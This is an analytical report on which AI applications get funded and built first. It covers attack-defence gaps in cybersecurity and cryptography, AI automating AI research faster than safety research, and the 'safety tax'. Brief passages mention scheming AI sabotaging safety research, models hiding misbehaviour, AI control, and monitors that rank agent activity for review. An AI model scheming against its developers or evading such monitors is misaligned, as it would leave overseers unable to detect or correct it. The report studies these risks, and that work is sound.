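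Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, are mainly responsible for deciding whether to release a model. The board and the trust must both approve if the case for release relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI creates similar risks anyway. Sharma recommends that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving any launch. If a new model would add 10% to Anthropic's revenue, that delay would cost about $1.7 billion in sales. The company could afford this, since by Mowshowitz's count it had $131 billion on hand before the share sale and took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026. But it had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so it needs its revenue to keep growing.

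The founders' votes protect them from impatient shareholders, so they have more freedom than most chief executives to back a slow or unprofitable application. Gadinis also expects the stock-market listing to make the company more open, because investors will ask questions. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. One such test for applications would be whether Anthropic keeps scarce chips on a protective product when coding would earn more.

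### Investors who can wait

Some investors do fund slow work. Alphabet, Google's parent company, set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs with AI, and outside investors added $600 million in March 2025. Xaira Therapeutics launched in 2024 with more than $1 billion for AI drug discovery. Periodic Labs raised $300 million in September 2025 to discover new materials in laboratories where robots run the experiments. Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose software for robots, raised $600 million that November, although robots that can do housework unaided were still far from the market.

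These investments are strong evidence that investors will fund some projects that take more than a year to reach the market. Medicine, pharmaceuticals and biotechnology together received $27 billion in 2025, more than three times as much as robotics. But drugs have advantages that many other slow projects lack. A successful drug can earn billions of dollars while its patent lasts. Large drug companies often buy a start-up or its best drug candidate before the final trials, so the first investors can sell early. Trials also proceed in stages, so investors can stop funding a drug if the results are poor.

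Insilico Medicine shows how an early result can help a company attract investment. The company, founded in 2014, used AI to design a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs. In a mid-stage trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial measured safety and how much air patients could breathe out, so the company got results without waiting to see how long patients lived.

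Budish and colleagues found that private companies in their data ran many cancer trials, but far fewer for the patients whose results would take longest. Large investments in AI for drugs could follow the same pattern, with plenty of money going to treatments for advanced disease and little to prevention.

Charitable money might fill some of these gaps. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has committed at least 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. At the first day's closing price, 5% of the company was worth about $87 billion, more than ten times what private investors put into AI cybersecurity in 2025. Much of that value comes from investors' hopes for coding tools and other business products, but the fund could spend it on applications that would never make a profit. How much this changes which applications get built first will depend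 on what the fund counts as a public benefit and how soon it can sell the shares.

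## Why the order matters: dangerous capabilities and their defences

Some AI capabilities help attackers, and the tools that protect people from them are separate products with their own customers, costs and delays. If investors prefer quick and profitable products, a dangerous capability may spread well before the defence against it.

### The gap between attack and defence

Let A be the date when attackers can first use a capability to do harm, and D the date when the defence against it is in wide use. The gap is

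G = D − A, or zero if D comes first

If an unprotected month costs h, the total harm is roughly h × G. D depends on more than when someone builds the defence:

D = max(T, U) + r

T is the date the tool works, U is the date its users can start installing it, and r is how long installation takes. Installation can't begin until both T and U have passed.

The table applies this to two invented cases. In both, a tool for repairing flaws in a type of software is ready in April 2028 and takes five months to install, and criminals become able to find those flaws in June 2028. Online shops can start installing the tool straight away. Hospitals can't change the software in their medical devices until a maintenance round begins in January 2029. A funder is considering paying to finish the tool four months early.

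| | Tool ready (T) | Installation starts | In wide use (D) | Gap after June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops | April 2028 | April 2028 | September 2028 | 3 months |
| Shops, with funding | December 2027 | December 2027 | May 2028 | none |
| Hospitals | April 2028 | January 2029 | June 2029 | 12 months |
| Hospitals, with funding | December 2027 | January 2029 | June 2029 | 12 months |

With the funding, the shops get the defence before the attack instead of after it. If attacks would cost them $50 million a month, the funding prevents $150 million of harm. It doesn't protect the hospitals any sooner, because the finished tool sits unused for longer. The funder would do better to help the hospitals start maintenance four months earlier, which would cut their gap to eight months.

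In practice, protection spreads gradually. If shops install the tool at a steady rate, 40% have it when the attacks begin, and an average of 30% are unprotected over the next three months. The harm without funding would then be about $45 million, unless attackers concentrate on the shops that are still unprotected.

Speeding up a tool that finds software flaws can also help attackers, because owners can use it to repair their software and criminals can use it to break in. If the funder's four-month speed-up also reaches criminals, the attacks begin in February 2028 instead of June, and the shops' gap is still three months. Funding therefore helps only if it makes D earlier by more than it makes A earlier. Delaying A also helps, which is one reason AI companies restrict access to their strongest security models.

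### More recorded flaws, but few exploited

Computer security is a good test of this argument because AI became much better at finding software flaws in 2026, and several organisations keep counts of what happens to those flaws. Most publicly disclosed flaws get an entry in a catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). VulnCheck, a firm that sells data about software flaws, counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a German report. Another tracker's count was slightly lower, and its total for all of 2025 was 48,150. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searches.

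Many of these flaws had been there for years, so a larger catalogue does not mean that software has become worse. People also have to know about a flaw before they can repair it. The danger depends on how many of the flaws attackers exploit in real attacks.

Garrity (2026) found in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report for VulnCheck, that new entries rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose by only 10%, to 495. The ratio of exploited flaws to new entries fell to 1.4%, from 2.7% in late 2023, and KIberblick reports that it was still about 1.4% in November. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to find, or 1.3%, so these flaws were no more likely to have been exploited than others.

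This is good evidence against the most alarming view, that each flaw AI finds soon leads to a break-in. Attackers already had far more known flaws than they used, so a longer list did not help them much. It also helps that many of the people using AI to look for flaws want to fix them.

However, the share of flaws exploited can stay the same while the danger grows. If attackers exploit 1.4% of flaws, they exploit about 670 out of 48,150, but 1,400 out of 100,000. The measured share is also too low when the catalogue is growing fast, because evidence of attacks arrives late. In the first half of 2026, the median exploited flaw joined VulnCheck's list 80 days after publication, down from 120 days in 2025. At that pace, many of the flaws recorded in October that attackers will eventually exploit are not yet on the list. The shorter delay may mean that attackers are getting faster, although better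 detection would also shorten it.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) is more worrying. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, the group counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. New disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google's totals for exploited flaws are much smaller than VulnCheck's, so the two must count differently, but both found that exploitation was growing more slowly than discovery.

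Google's researchers attribute the rise mainly to attackers quickly exploiting dangerous flaws that were already public, rather than to a large number of secret ones. An attack on a public flaw may become possible as soon as the details are out, but the defence is complete only when users have installed the fix. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, as summarised by the security company Tenable (2026), found that the median time to install a fix had risen from 32 to 43 days. A small share of flaws can evidently do a lot of damage, since exploited flaws were the most common way in, at 31% of breaches.

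### Has finding flaws outrun fixing them?

The most detailed public record of repairs comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and reports flaws to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. It publishes the totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

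| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The stages are not a strict sequence, because 3,225 of the reports went directly to maintainers without an outside review.

In the spring, maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them, or 6%, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The share later doubled to 12%, but the number of reported flaws still waiting for a fix tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. By this measure, flaws in open-source software have been found faster than maintainers have fixed them.

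VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. It counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, with just 15 new ones since September. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the ledger lists another 4,866 flaws as reported to maintainers.

The two counts of fixes measure different things. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, and that the ledger marks 217 of these as fixed. The broader count kept rising in the autumn. VulnCheck noted in September that Anthropic was claiming 421 fixes, so the total rose by 208 in about two months.

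Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, but VulnCheck also took the growing number of duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. Neither company is neutral, since VulnCheck sells data about flaws and Anthropic sells the model.

By Anthropic's own account, human review limits how fast it can report flaws, and it has confirmed some that it has not had the capacity to report. Some of the checking falls on maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and examined 34. Of those, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. The outside firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, but that figure doesn't cover reports that nobody reviewed.

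Better checking may lead to more fixes. KIberblick, which runs a small AI search for flaws and confirms each one before reporting it, says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. It sent an average of eight reports to each project, compared with about seven and a half for Anthropic, so the number of reports per project does not explain the difference in fix rates. But KIberblick chose only 15 projects, and their maintainers may have been unusually responsive.

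Large companies may be coping better, since they employ engineers to write fixes and can send updates to their customers, whereas a volunteer maintainer may have only an evening a week for this work. But the companies' repairs are harder to count, because Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly fix flaws in their own software, and these fixes do not appear in Anthropic's ledger, as KIberblick points out.

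Wilson (2026) notes in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* that a single update has recently contained up to 1,000 fixes, but warns that such counts are a poor guide to risk because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others. The same is true of Anthropic's backlog, since attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. If maintainers fix the most dangerous flaws first, a long backlog could do little harm.

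### When word of a flaw leaks

Attackers can learn of a flaw before the fix is ready, even if defenders find it first. Suppose researchers privately report a critical flaw in software that most websites use, and its developers need ten days to write a fix. If word leaks on the third day, attackers have a week to look for the flaw before it is fixed. During that week, large sites could limit access to their pages as a temporary defence.

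Releasing the fix creates a new risk for anyone slow to install it. Google's researchers found that attackers are getting better at using AI to study published fixes, as Greig reports. A small business may have nobody watching for emergencies and may take weeks to install it. Publicity would help, but it will be harder to get if such emergencies become common.

### A defence that was ready early

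On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the US government and did not publish their methods. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. A capability that companies develop largely because its results are easy to check, such as mathematics, can therefore create risks in a field they weren't aiming at.

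In this case the defence existed before the AI companies made their discoveries. Governments and cryptographers have long worried that a large quantum computer could break much of today's encryption. The US standards agency NIST has published replacements, called post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and do not share the new weaknesses. The gap therefore depends on how fast everyone switches. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching their own systems in several years' time, and now aim for the first half of 2027.

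Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch immediately. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the agency and two others also said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts similarly saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but thought businesses should switch quickly anyway.

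It makes sense to hurry even without an immediate threat. An organisation that needs three years to switch and waits until an attack works will be exposed for three years. Anthropic and OpenAI may delay the attack by withholding their methods, but they point out that other laboratories are advancing too.

A defence designed for quantum computers also works here partly by luck. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that organisations should be able to replace any algorithm quickly, instead of trusting a particular one. This would shorten the installation time, r, of defences against future attacks, including ones nobody has predicted.

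### Why the balance is not fixed

*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that whether AI favours cyber attackers or defenders is not predetermined and will differ from one tool to another. Better AI could favour attackers, because they need only one way into a network and defenders have to protect all of it. But up to the time of the report, AI had on balance helped defenders. Automatic tools can watch a whole network at once and respond as fast as an automated attack. Defenders can also share data and tools openly, whereas attackers usually have to work in secret.

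Withers thinks rising inference costs could change this. Suppose a company uses 2,000 programs. Scanning them all automatically at $1 per program would cost $2,000. Searching them all thoroughly with AI at $5,000 per program would cost $10 million, but an attacker could choose 20 and search those for $100,000. The company may then protect only its most important programs.

Sharing the cost could restore the defenders' advantage, because many companies use the same software and a single repair can protect all of them. If 1,000 companies split the $10 million, each pays $10,000. But each would prefer the others to pay, since the repair also protects companies that contribute nothing.

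Sophisticated cyber operations take months of preparation and thousands of hours of labour, which Withers gives as one reason cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If AI did most of this work, states could time attacks to support military action, and the attacks could unfold faster than officials can negotiate or respond. A repair that took the median 43 days would come too late to stop them.

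Unreliable AI also hurts defenders more than attackers. A hospital can't accept a repair tool that crashes one device in 50, but an attacker who doesn't mind collateral damage can still use a tool that fails most of the time.

The more flaws a program has, the less a given number of repairs helps. If a program has 50 serious flaws and its maintainers fix 40, there is an 80% chance that they fixed the one an attacker would have found at random. If it has 5,000, fixing 40 gives a chance of less than 1%. Withers considers the supply of flaws in complex software effectively inexhaustible, which would mean that defenders can't win just by finding more of them.

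Anthropic's ledger is weak evidence in the other direction. Of its 7,349 entries, 1,654 are duplicates of the company's own findings, so the models do keep finding the same flaws. But some duplicates may be one flaw that showed up in two ways, and a stronger model may find flaws that today's models miss. A good test would be to fix every flaw that one model finds in a program and then count how many its successor finds.

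### Defences that have to be manufactured

Withers notes that AI is easier to apply to computer security than to the physical world. This matters for defence because a software company can send the same fix to a million computers overnight, while a new vaccine has to go through trials, factories, transport and clinics.

In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published. US regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later, and people in many countries waited much longer for a dose. AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only days. An outbreak monitor would let production start earlier but would not make it faster. An attacker in biology also faces practical obstacles, so A may come later than the first warning signs from AI models suggest. But the defence has to reach far more people than it takes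 to carry out an attack, so it needs a longer head start, with factories, stocks of protective equipment and monitoring in place before anyone knows which disease is coming.

### How early applications change what comes later

Each defence discussed so far counters a particular attack, but Forethought's argument about early changes also applies to dangers unrelated to the application itself. Forethought's essay compares three possible paths.

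In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough lets it improve itself very quickly. Institutions much like today's then suddenly face extremely advanced systems, and safety research that lagged behind capability research has little time to catch up. The most useful preparation would be to plan how to automate safety research and perhaps how to coordinate a slowdown.

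In a "turbocharged economy", AI agents first speed up growth and research in many fields. People learn by trial and error to manage agents of roughly human ability, and society may become richer and more willing to pay for safety. It may also face mass unemployment, a few people making decisions in secret, or wars over new technologies. Legal and technical rules for AI agents would be especially valuable in this scenario.

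On the third path, "epistemics first", AI first improves how people find information, judge what is true and make decisions together. Governments and companies could then see dangers more clearly and avoid mistakes they would make today. Plans for large-scale cooperation that look hopeless now could become realistic, so they would be worth preparing.

Forethought considers the silent path unusually dangerous and would generally prefer the epistemic changes to come early. It is more confident that the order matters than about which order is likely. It also thinks the period before superhuman AI is worth studying, because technology rarely advances in large jumps and existing systems already seem close to transforming parts of society. People who expect a sudden jump to superhuman AI may see little point in this. The events of 2026 support Forethought's view, since AI has already changed how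 quickly people find software flaws and how urgently governments want to replace encryption. The silent path is still possible, because a rapid intelligence explosion could begin before most of the economy has changed.

Better forecasting and coordination could also make the world more dangerous if the wrong people get them first. A government that predicts its rivals' decisions much better than they predict its own could use that advantage to threaten them. A small group that coordinates well could fix prices or take power from a larger group that coordinates badly. Forethought says that AI built into information platforms could mislead people, and recommends finding ways to measure which tools deserve trust. Such measurements would protect users from bad tools, but would not stop the owner of a good one from keeping it private.

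This risk has the same form as the gap between attack and defence, with A as the date when the first group gets the tool and D as the date when everyone else does. The size of the risk depends on the tool. Two countries that want to verify an arms treaty both benefit from trusting the same monitoring system, so neither has much reason to keep it from the other. By contrast, a forecast of share prices is valuable mainly while competitors don't have it. Trading firms and armed forces can pay a lot for exclusive forecasts, so developers may first build the epistemic tools that are easiest to hoard.

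## Which AI research gets automated first

Forethought's "silent intelligence explosion" would begin with AI research automation, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and engineers. Some of that work makes models more capable, and some makes them safer. If AI speeds up capability research long before safety research, companies may build very powerful systems before they know how to control them.

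### AI companies as their own customers

An AI company is the first user of its own research tools and is well placed to improve them. It can train them on its records of past experiments, code and staff discussions, which competitors can't see, and its researchers can tell good answers from bad ones. Many results can be checked within hours, such as whether a program runs faster, so the work is well suited to reinforcement learning.

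The value of such a tool to its buyer, V, is also unusually high. If a company spends $10 billion a year on research and a tool makes that research 10% more productive, the tool is worth about $1 billion a year to the company before any sales. Selling it to programmers outside the company, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, helps cover the development cost.

A company that falls behind its rivals can lose customers quickly, so it has a reason to move fast. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028.

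### How much of the work AI does

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Most benchmarks test software engineering, so they are weak evidence of whether a model can choose a good idea. The paper proposes 14 measures. Besides benchmark scores, they include how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its computing power, and how often AI-written work has defects. Each is unreliable alone. For example, a fall in the number of researchers could mean that AI has replaced them or that the company is short of money.

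By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. At Google, about half of new code is AI-generated.

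In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* casts doubt on that figure. It asks whether the company would give up AI if its technical staff could do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. That is a much higher standard than writing four times as much code. If coding takes up half of a job and becomes ten times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times as fast.

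AI has advanced furthest at carrying out experiments that people have already defined. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Choosing what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The improvement over five months is more informative than either figure, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, and a model could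 beat those choices without having better judgement than researchers overall.

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work logs, messages and documents. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how far AI had automated it, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from general instructions while people supervised. It led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, and did none of the measured work with full autonomy. The grader may share blind spots with the model it grades, but its grading would need to have become far more lenient in six months to produce a rise this large.

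### From more code to faster progress

Writing more code does not guarantee better models. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI had sped up progress at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined benchmark results for released and unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Faster growth in computing did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

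The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

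If progress has doubled, individual researchers must have sped up much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. Models improve through more computing and through better methods. If each normally contributes half, and computing grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Improving methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally,

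speed of improvement in methods = √(labour × experiment computing)

so tripling the speed with the same computing takes nine times the labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to about ten. Cotra calls this very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. Extrapolating from one year of data at one company is risky, especially when most of the tasks measured have clear answers.

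Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, roughly a doubling of pace plausibly caused by AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

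These figures all cover either capability research alone or safety and capability research together. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI has helped safety teams as much as other teams. They suspect that safety research will be harder to speed up, partly because it is hard to tell whether safety has improved when a model hides its misbehaviour.

### A forecast for ten research areas

In 2026, Jan Wehner forecast which areas of AI research will first reach a tenfold speed-up, meaning that AI lets researchers do ten years' work in one. The forecast covers five areas of safety research and five of capability research. Wehner rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where 10 is most favourable to automation, and combined each area's ratings into a weighted average.

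| Research area | What it involves | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding | Software that lets a model use tools and work in steps | Capability | 7.35 |
| Training and inference efficiency | Getting the same performance from less computing | Capability | 7.09 |
| Data generation | Making and selecting training data | Capability | 6.22 |
| Post-training | Improving a model after its first round of training | Capability | 6.21 |
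| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing whether a model could help to cause serious harm | Safety | 5.93 |
| AI control | Preventing harm even if a model tries to cause it | Safety | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model | Safety | 5.53 |
| Pre-training algorithms | Better methods for the first round of training | Capability | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisor | Safety | 4.76 |
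| Alignment theory | Working out in principle how to give AI the intended goals | Safety | 4.04 |

Capability research scores 6.45 on average and safety research 5.21, so Wehner expects most capability areas to reach the tenfold speed-up before most safety areas. Pre-training is the exception, and scores lower than three safety areas. Researchers may have to train a large model to find out whether a new method works in one, and extra AI labour doesn't supply the chips for that.

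Wehner rated each area after skimming papers and AI-written reports about the daily work in it. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also gave ratings, which together made up three-eighths of the total weight, and Wehner's made up the other five-eighths. The next table averages the published ratings for each factor.

| Factor | Weight | Safety areas | Capability areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
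| Labour, not computing, limits progress | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Work is engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Tasks are short | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies have an incentive to automate it | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk that a scheming AI sabotages it | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Training data is available | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |

A scheming AI, one that secretly works against its developers, would have the most reason to sabotage safety research, because that research could expose it. This factor has little effect, and Wehner says removing it would not change the conclusion. Feedback matters far more. Without the feedback factor, the two averages would be almost equal, at 5.9 for safety and 6.0 for capability, because safety research needs less computing.

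Alignment theory comes last, even though it scores 10 out of 10 for being limited by labour. It scores only 1.4 for feedback, because nobody can test whether a theory of alignment is right.

Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and admits several weaknesses. The result is sensitive to the weights, and both the weights and the ratings are uncertain. The method leaves out how easily AI can split up the work, where human decisions hold it up, the effects of partial automation, and whether researchers would move between areas. A general improvement in AI could also speed up all ten areas at nearly the same time, which would make the order matter less. The scores also don't measure how long the gaps will be, so a difference of 1.2 points could correspond to a month or to several years.

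One reader objected that capability research may become slower to test, because checking whether a new model is better takes much longer once models can do tasks that take a week. Safety researchers already rely on quick substitute tests, since they can't give an AI enough power to take over and see whether it does. Another reader noted that the ratings assume the present approach to AI continues. If the next large advance needs an original idea, as the transformer design behind today's language models did, capability research may be less routine than the scores suggest.

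### AI agents doing safety research

In April 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison between AI agents and people on a safety problem. Both worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are.

The score measures how much of the gap between poor and perfect supervision a method closes:

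gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap.

Two researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. Anthropic reports that a group of Claude agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents worked for many more hours than the two researchers, although at $22.50 an hour they may still have been cheaper.

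This problem belongs to scalable oversight, which has the second-lowest score in Wehner's forecast. It was suitable for AI because somebody had already defined a numerical measure of success. By contrast, METR's staff found no useful results when models designed new AI evaluations, although Wehner rates evaluation highest among safety areas. Two cases are too few to overturn the ranking, but they suggest that the feedback available on a particular problem matters more for automation than the problem's field.

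AI also does some routine safety work. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag around 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further checks, and that people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. No human team could read everything the agents do, so this work depends on AI. But people may not see a serious problem if the system ranks it too low.

### The safety tax

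Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who works on risks from AI, uses the term "safety tax" for the investment in safety that a technology requires at each stage of its development. Most technologies have little effect on people's ability to make that investment. Better solar panels, for example, don't do much to help people research the dangers of solar panels. But AI can do both the research that makes AI more powerful and the research that makes it safe.

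A simple version of the argument assumes that every unit of capability research requires r units of safety research. AI multiplies the output of each capability researcher by m_C and that of each safety researcher by m_S. The share of researchers who must work on safety is then

share = (r × m_C) / (r × m_C + m_S)

Suppose safety needs 10% of researchers when there is no AI help, so r is 1/9. The other numbers are also invented.

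| | Capability speed-up (m_C) | Safety speed-up (m_S) | Share needed for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Equal help | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| Capability research automated first | 10 | 2 | 36% |
| Safety research automated first | 2 | 10 | 2% |

A company in a close race might accept a tax of 2% or 10%, but it would find 36% much harder to accept. AI could also make a high tax easier to accept by helping companies or governments agree on limits that they all follow.

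Cotton-Barratt expects r to change as well. AI systems about as capable as people have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, because they would struggle to build up power or a secret research laboratory. By the time AI is vastly superhuman, researchers may have a mature theory of how to make it safe. The tax is therefore probably highest for mildly to moderately superintelligent systems. A large gap between m_C and m_S is most likely in that period, because AI might do some kinds of research far better than people and others hardly at all.

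Cotton-Barratt holds this view with limited confidence. It assumes that safety methods will mature before AI becomes vastly superhuman, and that earlier systems will be safe enough to help develop those methods. A critic doubted that AI will become good at philosophical questions by default, since models improve fastest where answers are clearly right or wrong. Cotton-Barratt replied that designing safe AI mainly requires good reasoning about questions that have factual answers, even when nobody can test those answers directly. Developers could train this skill on toy problems whose answers they already know.

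### Remedies and their side effects

Wehner's preferred option is for safety-minded researchers and engineers to build their own tools for automating safety research, because trying to do so would expose problems that others could then work on. Wehner sees a significant risk that these tools would also speed up capability research, but expects them to help safety research much more.

Wehner also proposes giving safety research better feedback. Researchers could build benchmarks and "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. When researchers know a model's hidden goal, they can clearly score an AI agent that tries to find it.

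Finding a hidden goal takes coding, experiment design and analysis, which are also useful for capability research. So a company could train its models on the safety benchmark and then use the improved models for all its work.

Safety researchers could also publish their failed experiments, working notes and recorded discussions. Most papers describe only what worked, so an AI trained on them learns little about how researchers notice a dead end. Records of research on hidden goals have limited use for making a model faster, but their lessons about when to abandon an idea would help any researcher.

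Early access would give safety researchers a new model for perhaps a month before the company used it to improve capabilities. This has a smaller side effect on capabilities, provided that the company really waits. Waiting would be a large sacrifice, because a company that is progressing twice as fast loses twice as much progress during the delay. Reserved computing, where a company sets aside a fixed share of its chips for automated safety research, requires a similar sacrifice. Its results could still help capabilities research, since a method that lets a weak model supervise a strong one may help to train stronger models.

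A tool that speeds up capability research can still lower the share needed for safety if it speeds up safety research more. In the example that starts at 10%, a tool that speeds up safety research by 50% and capability research by 10% lowers the share to 7.5%. A tool that speeds up safety research by 20% and capability research by 50% raises it to 12%. Even the first tool makes powerful AI arrive sooner, and Chan and colleagues warn that laws and institutions may not speed up with it. Slowing capability research, for example through the proposed bans on self-improving AI, would lower the share without making powerful AI arrive sooner.

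### Commitments so far

OpenAI made the best-known promise to reserve computing power. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team trying to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share.

Anthropic reported that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research led by AI used about 12%. The company notes that safety research often needs less computing than training large models, so 6% of the computing could support more than 6% of the research. One week is a small sample, and the company has not promised to maintain that share.

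Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the evaluators will have access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams, and will check safety practices and report incidents.

Among public funders, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The project offers researchers grants and access to computing power. It supports alignment research in general, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone will automate that research.

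Outside evaluators could help settle whether capability research is pulling ahead of safety research. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies regularly survey their staff and compare how much AI helps safety teams with how much it helps the teams that train new models. Staff can misjudge their own speed, but if both groups overestimate it by a similar factor, the ratio will still be about right. That ratio determines how the safety tax changes, and a company could publish it without revealing how its models work.

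## Proposals to speed up protective applications

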